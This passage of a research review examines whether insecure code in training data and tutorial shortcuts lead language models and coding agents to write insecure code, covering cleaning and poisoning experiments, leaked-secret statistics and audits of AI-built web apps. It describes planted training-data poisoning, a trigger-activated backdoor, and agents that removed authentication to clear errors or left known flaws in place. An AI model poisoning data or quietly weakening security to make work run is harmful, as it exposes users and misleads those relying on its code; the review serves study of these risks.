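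The 1% and 6% rates cover functions of every kind, most of which never encrypt anything, handle a password or open a connection. Firouzi and Ghafari found a violation in 82% of Stack Overflow posts about encryption. A model writing encryption code draws on examples of encryption code, so the share of flawed examples among those matters far more than the share in the whole corpus.

### Similar flaws in the output

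Researchers often infer that flaws in training code cause flaws in model output because the two are similar. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) compares programs written by models and by people for code smells, which are signs of poor design such as overlong functions. It finds a strong correlation between the two sets of smells and suggests that smells in the training data cause those in the output. But the correlation could arise because people and models tend to make the same mistakes on some tasks, which could also explain why different models share mistakes.

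Tracing a generated program to particular training files doesn't remove the problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a tool that searches a training corpus for the code most similar to a model's output and presents the matches as the snippets most likely to have influenced it. That is a reasonable guess for a long and unusual function. But a line such as `verify=False` would match many files, and the model might have written it even if any one of them had been missing. The tool also needs access to the training corpus, which most developers of leading models do not publish.

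Some experiments put insecure code in the prompt, which changes the model's context but not its training data. Their results conflict. Sun and colleagues found that unsafe code elsewhere in a project made agents far more likely to repeat a memory error. *SoK* (2025) reports a test with 200 vulnerable functions covering 75 types of weakness, in which models shown the repaired function reproduced the flaw no less often than models shown the vulnerable one. A single example in a prompt is a much weaker influence than thousands of examples in training, so even a clear result from these experiments would not establish how training affects output.

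### Cleaning the training data

Improta and colleagues ran the largest experiment that can show causation. They fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model already trained on 2 trillion tokens, most of them code, by training them further on a smaller dataset. One copy trained on all 4,413,130 functions in that dataset, each paired with an English description. The other trained on the same dataset after the removal of 219,723 functions that Semgrep had flagged and another 37,253 with syntax errors. The researchers then had both copies write the same 551,641 functions, each from a description and the function's opening line, and ran Semgrep on the results.

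Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions written by the copy trained on all the data and 2.16% of those written by the copy trained on cleaned data. Cleaning the data did not noticeably harm the model's programming ability. The copies solved 51% and 50% of the HumanEval problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most of Semgrep's flags had nothing to do with security. The most common concerned maintainability, such as an `if` statement whose two branches do the same thing. Improta and colleagues report the total number of issues for each model and the percentage in each category, and multiplying the two gives the number of security issues:

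trained on everything: 73,251 × 6.87% ≈ 5,030

trained on cleaned data: 22,466 × 12.29% ≈ 2,760

Security issues therefore fell by 45%, while issues of all kinds fell by 69%. The same calculation for the other categories, and for DeepSeek-Coder before any fine-tuning, gives this table:

| Type of issue | Before fine-tuning | Trained on everything | Trained on cleaned data | Change due to cleaning |
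|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 27,830 | 47,880 | 13,760 | −71% |
| Best practice | 28,580 | 18,390 | 4,620 | −75% |
| Security | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 | −45% |
| Likely bugs | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |
| All | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

The 45% drop is strong evidence that insecure training code causes some insecure output, because the two copies had the same starting point, training procedure and tasks. It is also evidence that cleaning a fine-tuning set leaves much of the problem in place. After training on more than four million functions in which Semgrep found no flaws, the model still produced more than half as many security issues as before.

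Some of these probably came from pretraining. The researchers capped each training example at 1,024 tokens, so the cleaned set held at most about 0.2% as many tokens as the original training. The column for the model before fine-tuning supports this explanation. Fine-tuning on uncleaned code hardly changed the number of security issues, presumably because the model had already seen plenty of similar code. (The comparison is rough, since the original model also wrote twice as many functions with syntax errors.)

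The tasks themselves probably account for other flagged outputs. Improta and colleagues cleaned only the training functions, so some test descriptions were of functions that Semgrep would have flagged. If a description asks for an MD5 checksum, or for a function that loads a file in Python's `pickle` format, the model can't follow it without triggering a rule. Unsafe loading of stored data was the most common security issue in the training functions. No amount of cleaning would or should bring the count for such tasks to zero, since the model would have to ignore the descriptions.

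The gap between 45% and 69% also exaggerates how much harder security issues are to reduce than maintainability issues. Fine-tuning on uncleaned code had added about 20,000 maintainability issues, so there were more of them for cleaning to prevent. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the copy trained on cleaned data had about 50% fewer maintainability issues and 46% fewer security issues.

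Most syntax errors in the generated code do not come from faulty training examples. Only 0.84% of the training functions had syntax errors, but 7.13% of the generated functions did, and removing the faulty examples lowered that rate only to 6.68%. Cleaning removed Semgrep flags from an estimated 24,100 functions but caused new ones in an estimated 3,800. Both estimates follow from the overall rates and the reported odds ratio of 6.37, which compares the functions that Semgrep flagged for only one of the two copies.

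### One tool as cleaner and judge

The study used Semgrep both to choose which functions to remove from the training set and to grade the model's output. A model trained on code that passes Semgrep learns to write code that passes Semgrep. This overlaps with writing secure code, but the training set still contained the flaws Semgrep doesn't detect.

A simple estimate shows how much this could matter. Suppose Semgrep detects a fraction *r* of the security flaws in the output of the copy trained on everything, and cleaning has no effect on the flaws it misses. Then

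real reduction = *r* × 45%

Semgrep detected 54% of the flaws in GPT-4o's code in Firouzi and Ghafari's study. At that rate, the real reduction would be about 24%. It would be larger for one-line shortcuts, which scanners probably catch more often. The same would be true if removing the flaws a scanner detects also removed ones it misses, as it might if careless programmers make both. The reduction would be smaller if the model learned to write the same flaw in a form that no rule matches.

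To check the tool's accuracy, Improta and colleagues had two of their team read 400 randomly chosen flags, and the two judged 97.75% correct. This check could find false alarms but not missed flaws, and most flags in such a sample would concern maintainability or best practice. It would have been better to grade the output with a second tool or have reviewers read a few hundred unflagged functions.

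An example from the paper shows the difference between satisfying a rule and improving security. When asked to create "an hashed column using the listing id for the vehicle", the copy trained on everything used MD5, and the copy trained on cleaned data used SHA-256. The description names no algorithm, so cleaning changed the model's default, which is what someone worried about tutorial shortcuts would want. But hashing the number of a car listing probably protects nothing, so the MD5 version may have been harmless. Semgrep's message for this rule recommends SHA-256 or SHA-3, but SHA-256 would still be too fast for storing passwords.

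The researchers also trained each copy only once. Their significance tests compare hundreds of thousands of functions but don't account for chance differences between training runs. Such differences are unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one from 5.85% to 2.16%, but they could matter more for the security count, which is much smaller.

### Other cleaning experiments

*Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) reports a similar effect for code smells in three models. After fine-tuning on code without smells, the models' output contained 61% to 83% fewer smells than after fine-tuning on the original code. It contained 59% to 79% fewer than the output of the models with no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on the original code must have made the models worse, by roughly 5% to 22%. These results make it less likely that Improta and colleagues' overall result is peculiar to one model, but they do not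 extend Improta and colleagues' finding on security.

Xia and Alalfi did study security, but their experiment is too small to add much. They fine-tuned two copies of an older model, CodeT5, one on all 113,811 functions and one on only the functions that passed Bandit, then tested each copy on five prompts. Most of the output was broken. For the encryption prompt, the one closest to a tutorial shortcut, both copies wrote repeated checks on the function's parameters and never encrypted anything. For the shell command prompt, one copy repeated the same two lines 54 times.

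The two copies differed in security only on the database prompt. The copy trained on everything wrote an injectable SQL query, while the copy trained on cleaned data attempted a parameterised one. Neither function worked without corrections, and the safer one tested the username over and over in a single query. The researchers ran each prompt three times and got identical answers, so the repetitions added no information. They describe their evidence that cleaning helps as weak, which seems right.

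### Inserting flaws on purpose

The reverse experiment adds flaws to clean data. *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2023) does this to study *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a training set. Its dataset has 823 short descriptions of Python code, each with a safe snippet, and 255 of them also have an insecure snippet that does the same job. In one pair, the insecure snippet changes two settings so that the connection accepts any certificate instead of verifying it.

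The researchers fine-tuned two small pretrained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and trained a third model from scratch. When all the training snippets were safe, none of the models wrote a vulnerable snippet for the 100 test descriptions. The researchers then replaced 20 of the safe snippets, about 3% of the training set, with insecure ones and read all the output by hand.

| Type of flaw inserted | Relevant training examples made insecure (estimate) | Vulnerable output, CodeBERT | Vulnerable output, CodeT5+ | Vulnerable output, model trained from scratch |
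|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked user input, such as SQL injection | 20 of 75 | 12% | 41% | 9% |
| Insecure configuration, such as disabled certificate checks | 20 of 40 | 27% | 36% | 9% |
| Poor data protection, such as weak cryptography | 20 of 40 | 33% | 33% | 6% |

With 40 insecure snippets, just under 6% of the training set, the rate reached 81% in the worst case.

A tiny amount of bad data may appear to have an enormous effect because it made up much of the relevant training data. The figures in the second column are based on the assumption that the test descriptions came from the same pool of 255, which would leave about 40 training examples each for configuration and data protection. That matches the researchers' statement that they ran out of examples after inserting 40. If the assumption is right, 3% of the whole training set was about half of the examples that showed the models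 how to configure a connection or encrypt data, and 6% was nearly all of them. The models would then have produced insecure code somewhat less often than they had seen it in comparable examples.

This fits the idea that a model weighs the examples relevant to a prompt, and it explains why a corpus-wide rate of 1% is so uninformative. The experiment also shows that models can learn disabled checks and weak cryptography from examples. The rate without those examples was zero, so no other cause is plausible. The three models are tiny by current standards, and each percentage is based on 33 or 34 test descriptions.

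*Poison with Style* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It reports fine-tuning a model on the vulnerable files that CodeQL found among six million files from The Stack. For several weaknesses, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, the fine-tuned model did not write vulnerable code significantly more often. The paper attributes this to public code containing too few vulnerable files of each type. It also attributes the low rate of vulnerable code to the models' extensive safety training.

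This result agrees with the cleaning experiment on one point, although the two seem to conflict. Improta and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, uncleaned code barely changed the number of security issues. A model already trained on much of GitHub changes little when it is fine-tuned on more of the same flawed code, but it does change when the new code is consistently clean or when someone makes half of the relevant examples insecure.

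### How a review judges the literature

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code, and found ten that connect vulnerable training code with insecure output. The ten use quite different methods. Jahanshahi and Mockus audited training data but did not test any model, and they acknowledge that nobody had directly validated the effect on output. The Codex paper inferred the cause without changing the training data. A third study planted malicious hardware designs in the training data, and the model reproduced them when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

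In their review, He and colleagues conclude only that there is an association, unless an individual study isolates a cause. They say that few studies vary one property of a dataset while holding the model and prompts constant, and they call for better records of where training data came from. That caution suits the ten papers, but it may understate the security evidence as a whole, because they use the experiment by Improta and colleagues as evidence about syntax errors and do not list it among the ten. They may have left it out because its security figure has to be calculated.

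The review's opening example also shows, by accident, how familiar tutorial shortcuts have become. It is a Flask program with three marked defects, including an SQL injection, but it ends with `app.run(debug=True)`, which is unmarked.

### The missing test of tutorial origin

The cleaning experiments support the claim that insecure training code leads to insecure output, but they do not test whether that code comes from tutorials. *Optimizing AI-Assisted Code Generation* (2024) warns in a footnote that developers must train code generators to avoid default values and unsafe example code from documentation. The footnote gives no estimate of how much documentation contributes to insecure output.

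Improta and colleagues removed functions according to whether Semgrep flagged them, whatever their source. Several of their other choices would have filtered out the signs of a tutorial, or the tutorial itself:

- They deleted comments inside the code, where an author might write "demo only" or "use an environment variable in production". Xia and Alalfi deleted comments too.
- They removed usage examples from the descriptions, and dropped any function whose description contained a link.
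- They kept only functions. A tutorial script often sets its API key at the top of the file and starts the Flask server at the bottom, outside any function.
- They excluded functions with "test" in the name, since they wanted the model to write production code.

These decisions were sensible for measuring the effect of low-quality code in general. But a model that never sees "demo only" next to a shortcut cannot learn to keep the shortcut for demos. It might write more shortcuts in production code than a model trained on the original files, or the comments might make no difference. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because both versions of each training set lacked comments.

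Labelling code by source would be difficult even with the comments intact. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that about 11% of the files in the filtered Stack v2 had also appeared in other projects. For 62% of those files, the dataset listed the wrong project as the origin. Code also moves between types of source. *Ocassionally Secure* (2024) cites a study that traced vulnerable C++ snippets from Stack Overflow to 2,859 GitHub projects. A researcher who deleted every forum page from a corpus would miss those copies and count them as application code.

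### Does a stated purpose change the lesson?

Betley and colleagues' experiment on emergent misalignment comes closer to the question because it varied the reason given for insecure code. They found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by expressing hostility to humans. This wider misbehaviour did not appear when the training examples gave an educational reason for the insecure code.

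Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, gave models held-out programming tasks, mostly web applications in Flask, and had GPT-4o score the answers for security flaws. Models trained on insecure code with a stated educational purpose wrote insecure code at rates similar to those of models trained on the same kind of code without one, although the stated purpose limited how much the training affected other behaviour.

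If this result carried over to pretraining, a tutorial's explanation that its code is only for teaching would not stop a model from using the same code elsewhere. That would support the view that tutorials do harm even when they include warnings. But unlike a real corpus, the experiment's training code was insecure throughout, so the models had no secure production examples from which to learn to treat teaching and production code differently.

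Other experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that the contrast between training examples and the wording of instructions both matter. In one, the researchers added a special marker to insecure examples but not to an equal number of secure ones. The resulting model misbehaved in conversation only when the marker was present. In another, they trained models on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without it, though it often kept the capitals. An instruction that names a habit during training can apparently confine the habit to prompts that include the instruction.

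Some comments in public code name the insecure practice, such as "certificate check switched off so the example runs", while others give only the context, such as "This is for a class". These experiments don't show which kind is more common, or whether a few words in a comment would work as well as an instruction repeated in every example.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

In a decisive test, researchers would train the same small model from scratch on several versions of one corpus, with the comments left in. They couldn't use an existing code model because the training data of every such model already includes the tutorials. They would first label each file as teaching material (tutorials, documentation and forum answers) or application code. A similarity search like the one in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* could find copies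 of tutorial code inside repositories, so that the researchers could label them as teaching material too.

The last column below shows how often a model would hard-code keys if it only copied the invented corpus used earlier, where 20% of the code came from tutorials.

| Version of the corpus | What the comparison would show | Predicted rate of hard-coded keys |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The starting point | 24% |
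| Tutorials replaced with application code | The effect of having tutorials at all | 10% |
| Tutorials kept, with their shortcuts repaired | The effect of the shortcuts in tutorials | 8% |
| Applications kept, with their shortcuts repaired | The effect of shortcuts that application programmers took | 16% |
| Random files replaced with similar files | Whether editing the corpus has an effect of its own | 24% |

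Each version should have the same number of tokens. All the models should then go through identical post-training, and researchers should measure the rate before and after it. If tutorials are the source, repairing them should lower the rate at both points. If post-training teaches models to give the shortest answer that runs, the rates may differ before it and converge after it. If the rate falls most when the researchers repair application code, the habit comes mainly from working programmers rather than from tutorials.

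Training another pair of models could test whether comments teach a model where shortcuts belong. Both would learn from the unchanged code, one with comments and one without. The researchers would ask each for a classroom demo and for a production service. If comments have this effect, the model trained with them should show a larger difference between its two responses.

To avoid the weakness of the cleaning experiments, the tool that grades the output should be different from the one that repairs the corpus, and reviewers should read a sample of the programs that the grading tool passes. Some tasks should produce a certificate error, as in the test for coding agents proposed earlier.

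To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 24% and 16%, the researchers would need about 390 programs from each version. They would also need several training runs per version, because results may vary by chance between runs. A trial could use less computing by fine-tuning an existing model instead. Each of Improta and colleagues' training runs took about 48 hours on three consumer graphics cards. Fine-tuning could show whether tutorial code makes a model already trained on shortcuts produce more of them, but a negative result would mean little, because more of the same flawed code hardly changed such a model in the earlier experiments.

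## Whether the shortcuts reach deployed software

A tutorial shortcut in a model's answer does no harm until it becomes part of a running program. The user has to keep the code, commit it (save it to the project's history) and deploy it, which means putting the program where other people can use it. For any shortcut,

share deployed = share of answers with the shortcut × share of those that users commit × share of those that survive until deployment

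No study appears to have followed the same code through all three steps. Researchers have measured each step on different programs, written by different models, so the rates can't simply be multiplied.

### Keys and hashes in real conversations

Most audits of generated code use prompts that the auditors wrote. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) instead used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They found 82,843 conversations with code, about three-quarters of them from versions of GPT-3.5, and searched the code with OpenGrep, an open-source static analyser.

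Of 264 conversations that involved hash functions, 54, or about a fifth, broke at least one rule. Most of the Python flags came from a rule that matches any use of MD5, which appeared in 33 snippets. The rule for hashing passwords with MD5 matched only two snippets, so some of the other uses may have been harmless.

Weak random numbers looked much rarer. The researchers found 3,032 conversations with code that generated random numbers. After reading the flagged samples, they counted 17 cases of a weak generator, 15 of them in Java. That is about half a percent, but the 3,032 conversations include games, simulations and other uses that don't need a secure generator. The paper does not report how many involved passwords, keys or similar values, which do need one, so the failure rate among those could be far higher.

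The researchers first searched for keys using text patterns such as `CLIENT_SECRET`, but the raw count was misleading because many matches were placeholders written by ChatGPT. They then trained a classifier on 100,000 artificial strings, half realistic keys and half placeholders, and read the conversations it kept.

| Step | Conversations remaining |
|---|---|
| Text pattern matched | 1,380 |
| Classifier judged the string a real secret | 209 |
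| Researchers confirmed a real secret | 111 |
| User had not evidently supplied the secret | 27 |

A raw count would have been about twelve times the actual number of conversations with real secrets. In 84 of the 111 confirmed conversations, the user had pasted the key into the chat. These contained only 34 different keys, because some users repeated the same prompt. ChatGPT might have produced the key in the other 27, which make up 0.03% of the conversations with code.

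That small figure leaves out secrets that are easy to guess. The classifier learned to treat strings such as `password` as placeholders, but a program that protects its logins with the word `password` will still run, and an attacker can guess the word. The researchers also do not report checking the 1,171 conversations that the classifier discarded.

A model can still be at fault for hardcoding a key that the user supplied. When someone pastes a key and asks for a script, the model can write the key into the source or move it to an environment variable. Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't report which ChatGPT did, or what users did with the code afterwards.

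### Secrets in public commits

GitGuardian scans public GitHub commits, so its data cover committed code, which the chat logs don't. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than in 2024. Commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%, although GitGuardian presents AI as a driver of the growth in secrets.

In GitGuardian's best-known comparison, commits that named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, while the rate for all public commits was 1.5%. GitGuardian filters out most dummy values, so placeholders probably do not explain the gap.

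Claude Code's monthly rate peaked in August 2025 at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for commits by people alone. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, the same as for people. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate started falling after August, probably before the new model could have had much effect.

The annual and monthly figures are also inconsistent. An annual rate of 3.2% means 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, which is higher than the rate in any month. December's low rate should have pulled the average down considerably, because between a quarter and a third of the year's Claude Code commits were made that month. GitGuardian may have counted secrets differently in the two series. Both show a higher rate for Claude Code during much of the year, but the size of the annual gap is uncertain.

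Larger commits could account for nearly all of it. From April onwards, Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as others, until the two evened out late in the year. Dividing the ratio of the leak rates by the ratio of the sizes gives

(3.2% / 1.5%) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.07

On this rough estimate, a line in a Claude Code commit was only about 7% more likely to leak a secret than a line in any other commit.

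The kinds of project might differ too. Someone starting an application needs credentials to connect it to a database and other services, unlike someone fixing a typo in an old library. If people used Claude Code mostly for new projects, its commits would contain more secrets even if the agent handled keys as carefully as a person would. GitGuardian does not break down its comparison by project age.

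New kinds of key are a less convincing explanation. GitHub blocks many familiar types of key before they become public but is slower to cover new services. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek alone. Leaked keys for AI services rose by 81% in 2025 but still made up only 4.5% of all leaked secrets. To explain the whole gap, new kinds of key would have to make up roughly half of the secrets in Claude Code commits.

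Inexperience could also matter. GitHub gained about a third more active developers in 2025, and beginners may rely more on an agent and know less about handling keys. But the leak rate fell while Claude Code's monthly commits rose to more than two million, which is hard to explain if beginners caused most of the problem. A better test would compare commits by the same person in the same project, with and without the agent. That still would not show whether the developer or the agent added the key, and GitGuardian stresses that a developer can ignore an agent's warning or tell it to include the key.

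### What reviewers see

Many projects receive proposed changes as *pull requests*, which a maintainer can inspect before accepting. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) applied Semgrep to 675 pull requests from coding agents. Hard-coded credentials made up 48 of the findings, or 5.7%. That is about seven per 100 requests, although one request can contain several and some of the credentials may be placeholders.

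Maintainers caught some of these weaknesses, rejecting GitHub Copilot's pull requests more often when the code contained exposed credentials, injection flaws or inefficient regular expressions. Errors in certificate validation were among the main weaknesses in pull requests from Cursor, another coding tool, that were still awaiting a decision. Agents therefore do submit code with disabled or faulty certificate checks to real projects, even though short laboratory tasks rarely lead to them.

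Schreiber and Tippe (2025) report more favourable results for older public code. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, they collected 7,703 files in February 2024 in which a comment credited an AI tool, usually ChatGPT. CodeQL found no flaw in 87.9% of them. But CodeQL missed most of the flawed samples in Firouzi and Ghafari's test, so the true share of files without flaws is probably lower. People who credit an AI tool may also differ from those who don't.

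Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, trained a detector to recognise AI-written code so that they would not have to rely on credits. They applied it to the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. They found near-identical insecure templates in apparently unconnected projects, which they attribute to shared models. They also found that flaws from AI-written code lasted longer and spread to more files when human review was shallow.

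The detector's accuracy is a concern because the researchers tested it on human code from 2008 to 2010 and AI code from recent models. It could score well on that test by distinguishing old programming styles from new ones, and might then label modern human code as AI-written. Unrelated projects can also share a template because their programmers copied the same tutorial, as Android developers did with the empty `TrustManager`.

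### Applications with a secret anyone can guess

For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the security company Invicti generated 20,656 web applications with models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts asked for production-ready software, but 1,182 of the applications (5.7%) contained the string `supersecretkey`, which searches for realistic keys tend to miss.

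Each model tended to reuse certain secrets, and GPT-5's most common one was `supersecretjwt`. A restaurant ordering application that GPT-5 wrote used this string to sign the tokens that identify users. The researcher logged in as a customer, changed the role in the token from "customer" to "admin", and signed the new token with the guessed secret. The server accepted it and gave the researcher access to the admin pages.

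The string was in a configuration file, so moving keys out of the source code would not have helped. It is also a placeholder that works as a secret, so the application starts normally and nothing prompts the user to change it.

Invicti attributes the repeated strings to hard-coded secrets in the training data. That may explain why models hard-code secrets in general, but the differences between models need a further explanation, since their makers train on much of the same public code. The models may all learn the same general pattern, with each producing a few particular strings most often.

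Most alerts from Invicti's static analysers were false. The researcher checked a few dozen serious ones by hand, and only a handful were real. SQL injection and similar flaws were rarer than expected, especially in code from larger models, and hard-coded secrets had become the most frequent problem. The frequency of secrets is evidence against the view that strong models have mostly dropped tutorial shortcuts, at least for credentials and for models from late 2025. The main weakness of this evidence is that the count includes every appearance of the string, even in files that may not affect the running program.

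A smaller 2026 test produced similar results. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*, the security company Xint had AI build new applications and rework an existing one, then found 434 exploitable flaws. Of the 23 critical flaws, 11 were hard-coded or default secrets and six let an attacker run code through debug mode, so 17 were tutorial shortcuts. Injection flaws barely appeared. Both companies sell security testing, and neither deployed its applications for real users.

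Secure Code Warrior's *AI-Generated Code Introduces an Average of 15 Vulnerabilities Per Codebase* (2026) covers more models but reveals less about these shortcuts. The company, which sells security training, had sixteen models produce 1,760 codebases. The most common weakness was writing sensitive information to log files, which accounted for 8,543 confirmed findings, about a third of the total. Every codebase implemented the same expense-tracking application, so one feature of that design could affect the results many times.

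### Two hundred applications on the public internet

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) provides the best evidence about deployed software. The researchers searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, a service that builds websites from written instructions. From 74,800 repositories, they removed very small and very large ones, tutorials and illustrative examples. They then kept those in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the code. This left 9,041 applications, including 984 web applications with a working public address, from which they chose 200 at random.

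To find flaws, the researchers ran two coding agents on each application, each with two sets of security instructions. This produced 11,150 reports. They merged duplicates and excluded flaws that people had introduced, which left 2,125. Another agent then traced each possible attack through the code and tried a harmless version on the live site, reducing the total to 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed those and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

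Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one flaw, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of all flaws critical or high in severity. The largest group, at 29%, let users see or do things they had no permission for.

Deng and colleagues grouped the flaws into the broad categories used by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a list of the main security risks to web applications. They do not give separate figures for hard-coded credentials, weak cryptography and disabled checks. Cryptographic failures made up 9.4% of the flaws and affected 36.5% of the applications. Exposed secrets also appear in other categories, including authentication and supply-chain failures, so neither percentage is the rate for a single shortcut.

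A second classification, by how each flaw arose, is more useful. The table lists the groups closest to tutorial shortcuts, each with an example from the applications.

| How the flaw arose | Example | Flaws out of 1,186 |
|---|---|---|
| Design suited to a demo | Access tokens "encrypted" with Base64, which anyone can reverse, next to a comment reading "for demo" | 174 (14.7%) |
| A fix that weakened security | A login route with hard-coded credentials, added to get around an authentication error | 100 (8.4%) |
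| Unfinished temporary code | A login that never checks the password, below a note to add the check later | 50 (4.2%) |

Together these account for 27% of the flaws. Some of the 324 are not tutorial shortcuts in the strict sense, and the researchers placed other shortcuts elsewhere. For instance, they put storing passwords without hashing them in a much larger group for unstated security rules. A comment such as "for demo" also makes a flaw easier to assign to the first group, so the same shortcut without a comment might have gone into the larger one.

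The 100 weakened fixes fill a gap in the laboratory evidence, because agents building whole applications did run into errors and sometimes fixed them by removing the protection.

A public address does not prove that anyone relied on an application. Half of the 9,041 projects had their first and last commits within about eight days of each other, and some of the deployed ones may have been portfolio pieces or experiments. Base64 "encryption" is harmless on a site with invented data. But at least one of the 200 was a healthcare provider's platform, which exposed a large amount of customer information because it lacked access controls, not because of a tutorial shortcut.

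### Replaying the mistakes

Deng and colleagues also tested whether a different prompt or model would have prevented the flaws. They chose 70 flaws, restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran eight versions of this experiment, each three times per flaw, for 210 runs per version.

| Version | Runs in which the flaw returned |
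|---|---|
| Short, non-expert prompt with GPT-5.6 Terra | 54 (25.7%) |
| Same, plus "ready for production" | 23 (11.0%) |
| Same, plus a request to review the changes | 50 (23.8%) |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 96 (45.7%) |
| Short prompt with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 (39.5%) |
| Short prompt with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 (26.2%) |

The second row comes close to the comparison of demo and production prompts that the laboratory studies lacked. Its prompt added only the program's purpose, unlike the one in *Broken by Default*, and the flaws returned less than half as often. Flaws that came from a demo-like design appeared in 5 of 42 runs, down from 13 of 42. The agent could evidently write safer code but often did so only when the user mentioned production, which supports the view that models write what they are asked for.

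The phrase "ready for production" did not eliminate the problem, which agrees with Invicti's result from similar wording. The experiment also had no version that called the program a demo. Its 42 runs cover only 14 flaws, and the three runs on each flaw are not independent.

Detailed technical prompts led to less secure code, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgment about security. Asking the agent to review its changes barely helped, although models can often find flaws when asked about them directly. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned, across all eight versions, the agent acknowledged the risk but left the insecure code in place, often adding a warning or comment instead of a fix.

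### Documented cases

The best-known security record for this kind of software is CVE-2025-48757, which Deng and colleagues cite. It concerns websites built with Lovable, whose databases had inadequate *row-level security*, the rules that determine which rows each visitor may read. Attackers could reach user data without logging in, though the record doesn't describe a confirmed theft. The vulnerability is rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The case resembles a disabled check, but the rules were insufficient to begin with, and nobody has shown that the omission came from tutorials.

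In one of the 200 audited applications, the `CLAUDE.md` file told the agent to protect an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, so that the key could safely go into the public repository. The agent did so, and anyone who read the code could recover the key. The result combined weak cryptography with a hard-coded credential. An agent may also have written the instructions, since AI wrote almost all of the project.

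In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant. One gave access to all of a healthcare company's corporate documentation, and another gave full control of a financial technology start-up's server cluster. GitGuardian does not say whether a person or a model put the secrets there. Of the secrets that worked when they leaked in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

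### Compared with people

Early user studies reached different conclusions about whether an assistant makes programmers' code less secure. Perry and colleagues found that participants with Codex introduced more vulnerabilities than a control group and felt more confident in their solutions. Sandoval and colleagues found no comparable harm, and Schreiber and Tippe interpret the Sandoval results as favouring the group with an assistant. Both studies tested early tools that suggested code to a programmer who was still writing the program, so they provide little evidence about users who ask an agent for a whole application and never read the code.

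No newer experiment appears to have randomly assigned programmers to work with or without a current agent and then measured the security of their code. The closest substitute is an observational study, *SWE-chat* (2026), which ran Semgrep on real projects before and after each commit and counted the new findings. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits people and agents wrote together and 0.12 for commits people wrote alone.

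These rates account for commit size, unlike GitGuardian's. The small difference between the last two rates suggests that human involvement matters more than agent use, though people may also choose vibe coding for riskier kinds of programs. The flaws included SQL injection and unsafe file paths, so the comparison does not measure tutorial shortcuts alone.

Secure Code Warrior's *AI Trust Index* (2026), which replaced the July study with tests of models working as agents, gives different figures for the same comparison. It cites *SWE-chat* for rates of 0.08 for people and 0.76 for unreviewed AI-assisted code, a ratio of more than nine to one instead of about four to one. The index reports 0.24 confirmed vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines for GPT-6 Astra, its top-ranked model. That is three times the human rate the index cites and twice the human rate in *SWE-chat*, but Secure Code Warrior used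 more scanners and a single invented application, and it warns against direct comparison.

Deng and colleagues did not audit any applications written by people, so we can't tell whether their 91% is high, low or ordinary for small websites built in a hurry. At least one of the shortcuts was already common among human programmers. Years before models could write code on request, Fischer and colleagues found the empty `TrustManager`, which accepts any certificate, in about 14% of the free Android apps they searched.

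## Whether training can remove the shortcuts

When Improta and colleagues removed flagged functions from a fine-tuning set, security issues in a small model's code fell by nearly half. That changed only the training examples. A developer can also train a model directly to prefer a safe line, such as `api_key=os.environ["PAYMENT_KEY"]`, over an unsafe one with a hard-coded key, such as `api_key="pk_7f3a91c04e"`.

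An empty file contains no hard-coded key either, so a security rate means little unless someone has also measured whether the code works.

### Learning from repaired code

An early method, SVEN, learns from programs before and after a security fix. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) took these pairs from GitHub commits and kept about 1,600 programs after checking them by hand. SVEN trains a *prefix* and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The prefix is a short series of vectors that the model processes before the user's prompt and that steers everything after it. It has about a thousandth as many parameters as the model.

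Training makes the repaired version of a program more likely than the insecure one where the two differ, as they do at the key. Where they are identical, training penalises the prefix for changing the model's predictions, so training on keys should not change how the model writes a loop.

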